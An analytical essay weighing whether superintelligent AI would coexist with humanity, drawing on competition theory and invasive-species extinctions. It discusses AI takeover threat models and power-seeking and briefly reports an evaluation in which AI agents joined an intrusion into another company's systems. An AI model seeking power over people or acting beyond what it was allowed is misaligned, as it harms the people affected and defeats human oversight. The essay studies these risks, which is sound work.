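# Do more capable successor lineages usually coexist with their predecessors? The ecological and fossil evidence, and what it implies for AI

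## The argument that AI and humanity would coexist

In the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some people argue that AI would probably live alongside humans even if it surpassed them in nearly every ability, because species in nature mostly coexist or cooperate. This coexistence argument depends on the claim that when a more capable population arose or arrived, the population already there usually survived. Anyone can check that claim against living and fossil species.

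In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this conjecture with a mathematical model of two interacting populations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, lists as one point of disagreement whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor.

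*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. If the evidence from nature supports expecting coexistence, estimates like Hubinger's are probably too high, and people could survive the arrival of far more capable machines even after failing to give those machines the right goals. If coexistence in nature depends on particular conditions, it matters whether those conditions hold between people and AI, and whether anyone can maintain them.

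### The argument from routes to extinction

The argument has two full statements, and they work differently. Four AI researchers from McGill University, Google and the Université de Montréal published the better known of them in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety had called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, grant for the sake of argument that someone will build a superintelligence, an AI better than humans at almost any cognitive task. They then argue by elimination:

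1. One species drives another extinct in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering the climate or its surroundings until it can no longer live there.
2. None of the three applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI with its energy, materials and chips; AI cannot physically hunt people; and people decide how much AI affects the climate.
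3. Natural selection tends to produce cooperation and mutualism (a relationship from which both populations gain), and AI's dependence on people makes mutualism far likelier than competition.
4. AI could do without people only if everything from mining to chip-making ran without them. Getting there would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

They conclude that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, though not impossible.

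The argument depends heavily on the words "as it stands". The second premise describes AI in 2023, while the conclusion concerns a superintelligence that did not exist then, and only the fourth premise connects the two. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that with a fully automated economy a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. Their argument therefore depends on the economy not being fully automated, and AI companies and their customers have commercial reasons to automate it. The chances to intervene also depend on people noticing each step and being able to stop it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is very different from running a chip factory, but it is a bad sign for a premise that relies on oversight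 at every stage.

To refute the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones, the paper cites the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants and the resulting changes to the atmosphere may have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example does refute that idea, but it also weakens the paper's own case, because the plants' lack of hostility didn't protect other species from the environmental changes caused by their growth. When the paper applies this environmental route to AI, it discusses mainly carbon emissions, although an economy that AI ran for its own purposes could also change the use of land and water.

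The claim that natural selection favours mutualism also needs qualifying. Many mutualisms exist, but *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), which itself proposes mutualism between people and AI, warns that such relationships are rarely stable by default and can become exploitative when one side captures most of the benefit.

### The argument from how conflicts usually settle

The second statement is a reply to a premise that many people worried about AI share. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than humans, if their objectives were problematic, would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans as a means to whatever else they wanted. The reply, which draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, accepts that AI might be powerful and misaligned (that is, have goals its makers did not intend) and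 asks how powerful parties with clashing goals tend to end up. It adds two premises to the four above:

5. Such parties mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Eradication and subjugation make up a small share of outcomes.
6. Greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as eradication, so there is no reason to expect AI to break the pattern.

Species can coexist through mutualism, avoidance or indifference. In two standard examples of mutualism, Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, and people protect bees because bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer who meets a jellyfish avoids it because swimming away takes less effort than exterminating jellyfish. People are indifferent to most plankton, and indifference is probably the most common relation of all. A more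 capable AI might also find uses for people that a less able partner would miss. People do not trade with ants partly because the two cannot communicate, but an AI fluent in human languages would not face that obstacle.

This argument is more ambitious than the one in *Noema*, since it would hold even for an AI that no longer needed anyone, but its reasoning is weaker. Its examples are supposed to concern powerful agents with conflicting goals, yet they include plankton. People who accept the argument admit that indifference can kill, since farmers and loggers have destroyed rainforest species that they had no quarrel with. Even if capability makes every option easier, as the sixth premise holds, the choice among them still depends on how much easier each becomes and how large its payoff is, which the premise doesn't settle. Much avoidance in nature and in human affairs happens because a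 weaker party can still retaliate, and a wide enough gap in ability removes that danger.

Some hopes for coexistence do not depend on biological analogies. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) sorts current views into three groups. The first holds that people will stay economically necessary. The second holds that AI will stay subordinate, either because people set its goals or because the same law binds both. The third holds that the outcome depends on whether AI cares about people.

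### The gorilla problem and the second species

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the opposing argument its most familiar name, the gorilla problem, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Russell's definition of the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will need to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. People could lose that power by giving a very competent machine a slightly wrong objective, even if the machine is neither conscious nor malicious. Russell points out that the mathematician Alan Turing already expected in 1951 that machines would take control.

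Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls much the same idea the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo breaks the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will then gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident of the first claim and least confident of the second. Ngo also concedes that the reasoning about AI goals may rely too heavily on treating machines as if they were people, and that AI development is not fully analogous to human evolution.

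Critics say the short form of the argument leaves out too much. AI Impacts objects that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them, and that human dominance may come less from individual brains than from culture, the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. Brock (2026) argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness without identifying which capacities would put people in the gorilla's position. Brock is right, and case studies can help identify them. The objection from culture is less reassuring than it seems, because AI systems learn from the written record of human culture. If human dominance came from culture, AI has access to much of its source.

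*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on a discussion forum, uses the fossil record to argue against coexistence, on the grounds that large animals died out on continent after continent around the time people arrived. Its hopeful cases are Africa, where large animals evolved alongside people and losses were small, and dogs, which became human partners. Since both sides can cite examples from nature, choosing between them requires a consistent way of describing the cases.

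### What counts as coexistence

A *successor lineage* is a population that arises or arrives later than an existing one, its *predecessor*, and surpasses it in some ability that matters for survival, such as being more intelligent, growing taller or breeding faster. A population's *niche* consists of the resources and conditions it needs and its effects on them. *Coexistence* means that both populations persist indefinitely in the same region. *Displacement* means that the successor causes the predecessor to decline to extinction, locally or everywhere. This causal requirement matters most with fossils, because one population may vanish and another appear in its place without any sign that the second harmed the first.

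Coexistence in this sense leaves open how many of the predecessor remain and who is in charge. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from conflating three outcomes: the predecessor survives, it keeps its numbers and range, and it keeps control of its own future. Gorillas have managed only the first. Mountain gorillas came close to extinction in the 1980s, and conservation brought them back to around 1,000, according to Information Matters, but whether they last depends on what people decide. Dogs have survived in very large numbers but have almost no control over their future, since people manage much of their breeding and care.

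The two sides contradict each other less than they appear to, because Richards and colleagues argue about survival, while Russell and Ngo argue about control. If people lived on as gorillas do, that would confirm the gorilla problem and also count as coexistence. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's view that people might "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with AI if designers build safety in from the beginning. The argument from how conflicts settle blurs the distinction between survival and control. On that argument, AI would probably neither eradicate nor subjugate people, yet a future in which AI domesticates them counts as a tolerable form of mutualism.

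Recent models show that humans could also fare badly even if AI helps them or bargains peacefully with them. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can keep favouring some AI behaviour that helps people, but not enough of it to stop the human population from declining. Mohseni shows that a peaceful bargain acceptable to both parties can leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

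"Successor" also covers three different relations. A successor may be a descendant of its predecessor, as later humans were of earlier ones; a sister lineage that shares an ancestor with it, as modern humans did with Neanderthals; or an unrelated newcomer, as the first people in Australia were to the animals there. AI partly resembles each. It is like a descendant because people make it and train it on human writing, but people do not turn into AI as an ancestral population can turn into its descendants. It is like a sister lineage because it can do many of the same things as people, but it does not eat and cannot interbreed with them. It is like a newcomer because people may have no evolved defences against it, but no resident species ever designed its own invader or supplied it with power. Lo and Zhao note that AI systems already meet the usual conditions for natural selection: they replicate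 when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power and money. That makes biological comparison reasonable, but it does not make any single case a close match, so the conditions that led to an outcome are a better guide than how closely the species involved resemble people and AI.

### Evidence that would bear on each premise

The premises need different kinds of evidence. One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that there are only three routes to extinction. The claim about how relations "mostly" settle requires a count, and the result depends on which pairs of species the count includes. Fossil evidence has no bearing on whether AI competes with people now or how fast automation could proceed, because those are facts about machines and industry.

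| Premise | Would support it | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Species cause extinctions only by competition, hunting or environmental change | Well-studied extinctions all fit one of the three | A population that ended another way, such as by interbreeding with the newcomer or catching its diseases |
| None of these routes applies to AI | AI and people draw on separate resources, and people keep control of weapons and land | AI and people compete for the same electricity, water or land, or AI gains control of weapons |
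| Mutualism is likelier than competition | Mutualisms that lasted after one partner became far more powerful | Mutualisms that broke down once one partner stopped needing the other |
| Full automation would be slow and open to intervention | Many steps in the supply chain still need people, who can halt the process | Rapid automation, or AI systems that act without their overseers' knowledge |
| Relations mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference | Most predecessors survive contact with a more capable successor that uses the same region | Survival is common only among species that barely affect each other |
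| Greater capability does not change the pattern | Survival rates stay level as the gap in ability widens | Survival rates fall as the gap widens |
| Greater intelligence brings control over other species (the opposing argument) | Control follows differences in intelligence across many species | Control follows something else, such as numbers, or humans are the only case |

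## When two competitors can share the same resources

The claim that relations in nature mostly settle peacefully gets much of its support from pairs that barely affect each other, such as people and plankton. Two populations that need the same food or space are a harder test of the claim. Ecologists have studied such competition in the laboratory for about ninety years, and they have a fairly exact theory of when the weaker competitor survives.

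### Gause's experiments and the exclusion principle

For the experiments in *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause (1934) grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled freshwater organism, in test tubes of liquid containing bacteria and yeast. Each species multiplied to a steady number when grown alone. In pairs, *P. caudatum* died out with *P. aurelia* but survived with *P. bursaria*. Diet explains the difference, as Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* ate the same bacteria suspended in the liquid, whereas *P. bursaria* got most of its food from the yeast.

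The losing species was still better in one respect. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but tolerated waste products less well. Which species had the advantage therefore depended on whether success required using up food quickly or surviving in fouled water. A successor can likewise surpass its predecessor in one important ability and still be the weaker competitor overall.

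In 1960 the ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized the competitive exclusion principle as "complete competitors cannot coexist." Buche (2020), in *Niche and fitness differences across environmental conditions and ecosystem types*, explains that two species with identical limiting resources (the ones scarce enough to hold their numbers down) cannot persist together, so a place can support at most as many species as it has limiting factors. Buche also describes the ecologist David Tilman's explanation for a single scarce resource. Every species needs some minimum level of the resource to maintain its population. The species with the lowest minimum keeps multiplying until it has reduced the resource below what its rival needs, and the rival declines even if neither species attacks the other.

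No two real species have exactly the same needs, so the principle doesn't determine how much they can share and still coexist, and working that out takes some algebra.

### The condition for coexistence

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down what became the standard model of two competing populations. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give it in this form:

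Species 1: (1/N₁) · dN₁/dt = r₁ (1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

Species 2: (1/N₂) · dN₂/dt = r₂ (1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and the left side of each equation is the growth rate per individual. For species 1, r₁ is that rate when nothing limits it. The bracket starts at 1, and each member of species 1 lowers it by α₁₁, while each member of species 2 lowers it by α₁₂. So α₁₁ measures how strongly species 1 limits itself, and α₁₂ measures how strongly species 2 limits species 1. Species 1 stops growing when the bracket reaches zero and shrinks when it is negative.

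To find out whether the two can coexist, suppose that species 1 has dwindled to almost nothing and species 2 has the place to itself. Species 2 levels off where its own bracket is zero, which happens at N₂ = 1/α₂₂. Putting that number into the first equation, with N₁ close to zero, gives the growth rate of species 1 when rare:

r₁ (1 − α₁₂/α₂₂)

This is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. That is, species 1 recovers if species 2 limits itself more than it limits species 1. Likewise, species 2 recovers if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist.

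The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote these conditions in terms of two quantities that are easier to interpret:

Niche overlap: ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

Fitness ratio: κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

Overlap compares how much the two species limit each other with how much each limits itself. It is 0 if neither affects the other, and 1 if, on average, a rival does as much harm as a member of one's own species. The fitness ratio compares how well the two withstand competition from all sides, and it is above 1 when species 1 is the stronger. Multiplying ρ by the fitness ratio gives α₂₁/α₁₁, and dividing ρ by it gives α₁₂/α₂₂. Those are the two fractions that have to stay below 1, so the conditions for recovery combine into one line:

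ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

If species 1 is the stronger, the left half holds automatically, and the weaker species survives as long as its rival's advantage is less than 1/ρ. Setting both growth rates to zero also gives the weaker species' final population, which, as a fraction of its population when alone, is (1 − ρ × advantage) / (1 − ρ²). The table applies these formulas to a rival with a 1.5-fold advantage.

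| Overlap (ρ) | Largest advantage the weaker species can survive | Its growth rate when rare, facing a 1.5-fold advantage | Numbers it keeps, compared with living alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Tenfold | 85% of its maximum | 86% |
| 0.5 | Twofold | 25% of its maximum | 33% |
| 0.9 | About 1.1-fold | Negative | None: it dies out |

The larger the stronger species' advantage, the smaller the overlap must be for the weaker species to survive. With a hundredfold advantage, the overlap must be below 0.01. Even when the two can coexist, the weaker species may survive only in small numbers. At an overlap of 0.5 and a 1.9-fold advantage, for example, it keeps only about 7% of the numbers it would have alone.

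This counts against the premise that greater capability does not change how relations between species settle. In the model, if capability brings a competitive advantage, it changes the outcome unless overlap also falls. Greater capability could reduce overlap, ρ, by making it easier for a party to live on something else, but it could also raise ρ by letting that party exploit resources it previously left to its rival. The equations do not determine which effect is larger.

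Overlap and advantage also don't vary independently. In a model where each species prefers one part of a range of foods, such as seeds of a certain size, Song and colleagues show that a shift in preference generally changes both. When two species are nearly identical, the difference between them changes the fitness ratio in proportion to its size, but reduces overlap only in proportion to its square. For example, a difference that gives one species a 1% advantage might lower the overlap from 1 to 0.9999, which is enough to offset an advantage of only about 0.01%. So unless two species are exactly equal, they need a substantial difference to coexist stably.

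### The plankton paradox and what relaxes the rule

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that a lake can hold dozens of species of phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae and similar organisms), even though they all float in the same water and need light and much the same few nutrients. By the exclusion principle, most of them should have disappeared. Hutchinson suggested that conditions in the water change too often for any species to eliminate the others.

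A changing environment isn't enough for two competitors to coexist, because it may only slow the weaker one's decline. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) explains the stricter test that Chesson applied to variable environments: each species must be able to recover when rare, averaged over good and bad periods. Species can pass this test through the storage effect. Suppose two desert plants do well in different years, and both have seeds that can lie dormant in the soil. When one plant is rare, it faces little competition in its good years because the common species is doing badly, and its dormant seeds survive its bad years. The common species doesn't get the same benefit, because its good years are always crowded.

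Field evidence suggests this happens fairly often. Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026), in *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, reviewed 84 studies that applied Chesson's framework to real communities. The storage effect helped a rare species recover in 69% of the cases they could score. Those cases came from only eight studies, though, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 84%, so the true figure could be as low as about half. A second effect of fluctuation, in which some species gain more than others from an unsteady resource supply, helped in only 49% of cases. Mechanisms that need no fluctuation, such as dividing up resources, had a positive combined effect in 79%.

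Some of those other mechanisms involve refuges and predators, which Barabás and colleagues count as limiting factors alongside food. A refuge is a place that the stronger competitor cannot use. Members of the weaker species that live there compete mainly with each other, so the overlap between the two species falls. Predators can promote coexistence or prevent it. If each species has its own specialised enemies, a species that becomes rare recovers because its enemies decline too. If one predator eats both, the prey species that can keep growing under the heaviest predation may exclude the other, just as the species that can live on the least food does. At most five of the 84 studies that Adler and colleagues reviewed looked at natural enemies, so how much protection these enemies usually give is largely unknown.

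These protections last only while the stronger competitor cannot remove them. If a successor could enter the refuge, kill off the predators or even out the fluctuations, the simple two-species condition would apply again.

### What the measurements show

Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, gathered published measurements on 1,018 pairs of species from 29 data sets: 459 pairs of annual plants, 261 of perennial plants, 170 of phytoplankton, and 128 of bacteria or yeast. The original studies had defined niche and fitness differences in different ways, so the team converted them to a single definition, which compares a species' growth rate without competitors, when rare among an established rival, and when facing a rival with an identical niche. They had enough information to do this for 953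 pairs. The team then calculated whether each pair would coexist in the long run, so the outcomes are predictions from mostly short experiments.

Whether two species should coexist depended mostly on how far their needs overlapped. The median niche difference (1 − ρ) was 0.864 among species in pairs that should coexist and 0.019 among the others, while the median fitness differences were similar, at 0.362 and 0.411 respectively. In Chesson's terms, the typical coexisting species had an overlap with its rival of about 0.14, low enough to survive a sevenfold disadvantage, while a typical species from the other pairs had an overlap of 0.98 and could survive a disadvantage of only 2%. In both groups the stronger competitor was typically about 1.6 or 1.7 times as strong as the weaker one.

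The closest thing to an overall rate of coexistence comes from how the pairs clustered. Most fell into two clusters, each with roughly 40% of the pairs. In one, niche differences were low and the species were usually predicted not to coexist, while in the other, niche differences were high and coexistence was usually predicted. So among competitors that ecologists have measured, exclusion is predicted about as often as coexistence. Pairs in which one species did better with the other present were less common than pairs that competed weakly enough to coexist, which is some evidence against the claim that nature tends towards mutualism.

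These results may not apply to successor lineages. Most of the species already lived near each other, so the sample tends to miss pairs in which one eliminated the other long ago. Buche and colleagues note that competitive strength mattered more in studies of species with no shared history, such as an alien water fern and its native relative in New Zealand. The species in their data are also almost all plants and microbes. The typical fitness advantage was less than twofold, so the finding that fitness differences mattered little does not extend to very large ones. By Chesson's condition, a species with a tenfold advantage excludes any rival whose overlap with it is above 0.1.

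### Disputes over measurement

Ecologists have published eleven ways to calculate niche and fitness differences, and these can give conflicting results for the same data. In one of Buche's experiments, two strains of cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) competed under lights of different colours and at several doses of the weedkiller atrazine. By one definition, atrazine made coexistence more likely under every kind of light but one, while by another, the strains could coexist only under blue light, and only in some of the cultures. The thesis also found that fitness differences did matter among annual and perennial plants under two of the three definitions tested, so even the main result of the 2022 study is less firm for plants than its title suggests. *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales*, by Spaak, Ke and colleagues, points out that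 researchers have had little guidance on how or why the methods differ.

The number of species also matters. The finding in *Species richness increases fitness differences, but does not affect niche differences* (Spaak, Carpentier and De Laender, 2021) implies that two species able to coexist in a laboratory dish may not coexist in a crowded lake.

Predictions of coexistence can also depend on which competition model a researcher chooses. Using a 2022 experiment on six annual plants, researchers had predicted that a modest drought would switch 10 of the 15 possible pairs from coexistence to exclusion or the reverse. Armitage (2024), in *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour*, fitted seven slightly different models to the same data and found three that predicted withheld data better than the original model. Under the one Armitage preferred, only four pairs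 were more likely than not to switch, and the original study had scored two of those as unchanged. Even under the original model, the data clearly supported only 9 of the 30 predictions, and the other 21 were too close to the boundary between coexistence and exclusion to call.

Ecologists could settle many of these arguments by checking such predictions against what later happens, but they seldom do. Of the 64 studies in Adler and colleagues' review that fitted a model, six tested it on independent data. Some checks have gone well. In one, a model fitted to short competition experiments described the populations well over a longer period. But several common errors make coexistence look easier than it is. If researchers miscount a species' competitors, they tend to overestimate how much it limits itself and underestimate how much its rivals limit it, and so underestimate the overlap between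 them. Ignoring individuals that arrive from outside a small study plot also exaggerates self-limitation. Leaving out something that affects both species, such as soil quality, can even make competitors appear to help each other.

A study of reef fish appears to count against exclusion on a larger scale. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes Does Not Conform to Competitive Exclusion–Based …* (Um, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) reports which species lived on 17 small reefs in a lagoon of the Great Barrier Reef, sorted by diet. If competition limits how many species with the same diet can fit on a reef, each diet's share of the species should vary little from reef to reef. Instead, the shares of three groups varied significantly more than expected by chance, and the variance for coral-eaters was about twice the expected value. This is evidence against exclusion by diet, although unmeasured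 differences between the reefs could hide its effects.

The other test is less convincing, because the formula Um and colleagues print implies the opposite of their conclusion. Competing species should share reefs less often than chance would predict, and they conclude that these fish shared reefs at least as often as chance. The formula multiplies the number of reefs where only the first species lives by the number where only the second lives, so a high score means separation. Two species found on eight reefs each would score 64 if they never shared a reef and 0 if they always did. Plankton-eaters and two groups of invertebrate-eaters scored significantly higher than chance. Those fish seem to have avoided each other's reefs, as competition would predict, though they may have preferred different surroundings. Competition among reef fish is common. A review that Um and colleagues cite found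 that it measurably affected growth, survival or similar traits in 56% of tests between species.

### What the theory cannot predict

Researchers cannot use Chesson's condition to predict whether a predecessor will survive unless they have measured its niche overlap with its successor. If the successor has a tenfold competitive advantage, the predecessor can survive at an overlap of 0.05 but not at 0.2. Ancestry is a poor substitute for measurement, because in many of the studies that Adler and colleagues reviewed, the evolutionary distance between two species predicted the gap in their competitive ability better than it predicted their niche differences. An unfamiliar kind of competitor could therefore still need the same things as the resident. To measure overlap, researchers have to observe how each population grows when it is rare and the other is common, and nobody has such measurements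 for people and AI. How far the two would draw on the same resources depends on facts about energy, land and industry that cannot be derived from the equations.

The condition also assumes that the strength of each effect stays fixed. A successor that keeps improving, or that rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, changes ρ and the fitness ratio, so a pair that meets the condition today can fail it later. The equations also cover only the harm populations do to each other by using things up or getting in the way. A predecessor that has almost no overlap with its successor could easily meet the condition and still die out because the successor hunted it or destroyed its habitat.

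## What happens when a strong competitor is introduced

Most predictions of coexistence rest on short experiments, but people have also run much longer ones, usually unintentionally, by introducing species to places they could not have reached alone. The residents there meet a newcomer they did not evolve with, and biologists can see decades later which residents are left. However, many introduced species are not better than the residents in any important way, so they are not successor lineages. People also often cleared land or hunted in the same places, which makes it harder to tell why a species disappeared.

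### Introduced plants and native plants

In 2008 the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines published a study of introduced species on islands. According to a New York Times article on their work (2008), New Zealand has 2,069 naturalised plant species, meaning introduced plants that now spread without help. They outnumber the native plant species, but botanists have documented only three extinctions of native plants there.

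Birds have fared much worse. *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* (Clavero and García-Berthou, 2005) cites a count by the conservation group BirdLife International in which invasive species contributed to 65 of 129 bird extinctions, more than any other cause. This is because introduced plants mostly compete with native plants for light, water and soil, while the introduced animals that harm birds most are mammals, such as rats and cats, that eat them.

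Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, found the same contrast worldwide. Introduced predators and diseases have caused many well-documented extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes, but competition from introduced species has caused surprisingly few. Nearly 20% of North America's plant species are introduced species that have naturalised, and there is little or no evidence that they have eliminated any native species.

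Davis considered two explanations. Competition may take longer than predation to eliminate a species, or it may be less dangerous. Davis favoured the second, partly because of two theories. According to one, newcomers establish themselves when resources are going unused, for example after a fire, so they need not take much from the residents. The other, the unified neutral theory, assumes that all species at the same level of a food chain compete equally well. Their numbers then drift by chance, and a common species takes a very long time to disappear. Neither theory fits a newcomer that is much stronger than the residents. The neutral theory assumes that no such newcomer exists, and a species that can take resources from the residents doesn't have to wait for unused ones.

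### The brown tree snake on Guam

According to The New York Times, Sax's explanation for the contrast is that a predator can eat its prey wherever the prey lives. A competitor's advantage usually varies from place to place, so a native plant that does better in deep shade or poor soil can survive there. Predators also kill directly, whereas competitors mostly leave less for others to live on. And a predator with several kinds of prey does not starve when one of them becomes rare, so it can keep killing the last survivors.

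The brown tree snake shows how fast an introduced species can spread and eliminate native ones. This nocturnal climber from Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands reached the Pacific island of Guam by accident during or shortly after the Second World War, probably from a very small number of founders. For the first two decades, hardly anyone recognised how far it had spread or what effect it was having. By the 1980s it had spread through every land habitat and reached densities above 50 snakes per hectare, according to *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals*. Rodda and Savidge (2007), in *Biology and impacts of Pacific island invasive species*, report that the snake eliminated 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding birds, including 10 of its 12 forest species, and severely reduced the other two forest species.

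Wiles, Bart and colleagues (2003), in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, used surveys from northern Guam between 1976 and 1998 to measure how quickly bird populations collapsed. Declines of at least 90% took an average of 8.9 years along three roadside routes and 1.6 years in a 100-hectare patch of forest. Large birds lasted longer, but their size seemed only to delay their disappearance. The birds most likely to coexist with the snake were those that could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon, and they had no means of creating such refuges themselves.

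Some of these losses were permanent. In 2023 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2023) removed the bridled white-eye, a small Guam bird last reliably seen in 1983, from the list of protected species because it was extinct. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Pacific News Minute* (2023) reports that the agency blamed habitat loss and hunting as well as the snake, so the snake may not have been the only cause. The Guam kingfisher, or sihek, disappeared from the wild, and CBS News' *Brookfield Zoo continues part in effort to restore population* reported in September 2026 that several zoos were still working to bring it back. The kingfisher survived because a third party, people, could move some of the birds to safety.

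### Grey squirrels, red squirrels and squirrelpox

Competition can displace a resident too, and a disease carried by the competitor can greatly speed up the displacement. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, people released North American grey squirrels at a few sites in the United Kingdom. By 2017 there were more than two million, according to *Effects of conservation management of landscapes and vertebrate communities*. The native red squirrel, once widespread, had fallen to about 160,000 by 2014, three-quarters of them in Scotland, mostly where greys were absent or did not carry the disease.

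Grey squirrels can reduce red squirrel populations by competing for resources alone. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* notes that greys cause reds to decline through competition and that the squirrelpox virus is absent from mainland Europe. In Italy, greys also pass on a parasitic worm that lowers the survival of reds. In Britain, many greys carry squirrelpox but rarely fall ill, while infected reds usually die. Outbreaks can cut a red population's density by up to 90%. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* describes epidemiological modelling which suggests that greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when they carry the virus. Models that included only competition could not reproduce the speed or pattern of the reds' decline in Norfolk.

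Ecologists call this apparent competition, because one species harms another through a shared enemy even if the two never compete for food. In the two-species condition for coexistence, the virus increases the harm greys do to reds and leaves the harm reds do to greys about the same. This raises the overlap between them and widens the greys' advantage, both of which make it harder for reds to survive. Habitat can still slow the process. Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003), in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, note that some red squirrels have long survived alongside greys in mainly coniferous forest.

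The argument from routes to extinction also leaves out disease, since it covers only competition, hunting and environmental change. Grey squirrels displace red squirrels partly by carrying a virus that they tolerate and red squirrels do not. A defender could stretch "over-consumption" to include the virus, because it multiplies inside its host, but the successor here is the grey squirrel, which does not consume red squirrels.

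### Whether nonhuman species drive less intelligent ones extinct

Richards and colleagues accept that some species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, and usually cite humans, but say they are "unaware of any nonhuman example." The Guam snake is not a counterexample, because nobody thinks it is more intelligent than the birds it ate.

Rats and cats are better counterexamples. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) cites an estimate that introduced rodents and cats helped cause 44% of modern extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. Animal intelligence is difficult to compare across species, but few people would rank a lizard above a cat, so the remark is probably wrong. The examples do not show that intelligence made rats and cats so destructive, however. Hunting ability, fast breeding and prey without suitable defences could explain most of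 the damage.

People carried these predators to the places where they did the damage, so people are partly responsible. But transport explains only how the predators reached their prey, and the predators did the killing. Excluding these cases because people moved the animals would also mean excluding New Zealand's naturalised plants, which are among the best evidence for coexistence. Human involvement also doesn't make introductions less relevant to AI, since people are building and spreading AI too.

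People released the carnivorous rosy wolfsnail on several Pacific islands to control the giant African land snail, another introduced species. According to Peh and Bird, the wolfsnail instead wiped out 51 native species of one family of tree snails in less than ten years. In Lake Victoria, about 300 species of cichlid fish disappeared after people introduced the Nile perch, though overfishing and nutrient pollution made the losses worse.

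### The dispute over the extinction records

Estimates of how often introduced species cause extinctions depend heavily on how researchers read the records. In 2004 Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla searched the Red List, the main international database of threatened and extinct species, and concluded that the importance of introduced species was unproven. They attributed only ten of 762 extinctions (fewer than 2%) to introduced species, all of them extinctions of land plants.

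Clavero and García-Berthou replied that the search had relied on a field that was almost always empty. Only 39 of the 762 entries used the database's standard classification of threats, and none of the 129 extinct birds had a cause entered there, though the causes of many were well known. Other parts of the entries often described what had happened. According to one, the robust white-eye of Lord Howe Island, Australia, was common before 1918, and its population collapsed after black rats arrived.

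They then reread the entries for all 680 extinct animals and found a cause for 170. Invaders had a part in 91 of those (54%) and were the only cause given for 34 (20%). This convincingly rebuts the 2% figure, because a missing cause doesn't show that invaders were harmless. But 54% may be too high, since it covers only extinctions with a recorded cause, and biologists may find a cause more easily when rats arrive and a bird vanishes soon afterwards than when a species slowly dwindles. The 91 cases are 13% of all 680 extinctions, which is too low if invaders also had a part in some of the unexplained losses.

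Peh and Bird published a newer count in February 2026, using Red List data up to October 2023. Of 981 species that are extinct or survive only in captivity, 9% were lost to invaders alone. Another 13% were lost to several causes including invaders, and a further 13% to several causes that likely or possibly included them. Peh and Bird class the remaining 66% as unrelated to invaders, but that group probably includes many unexplained losses, because they also report that only about a quarter of extinctions have a known cause.

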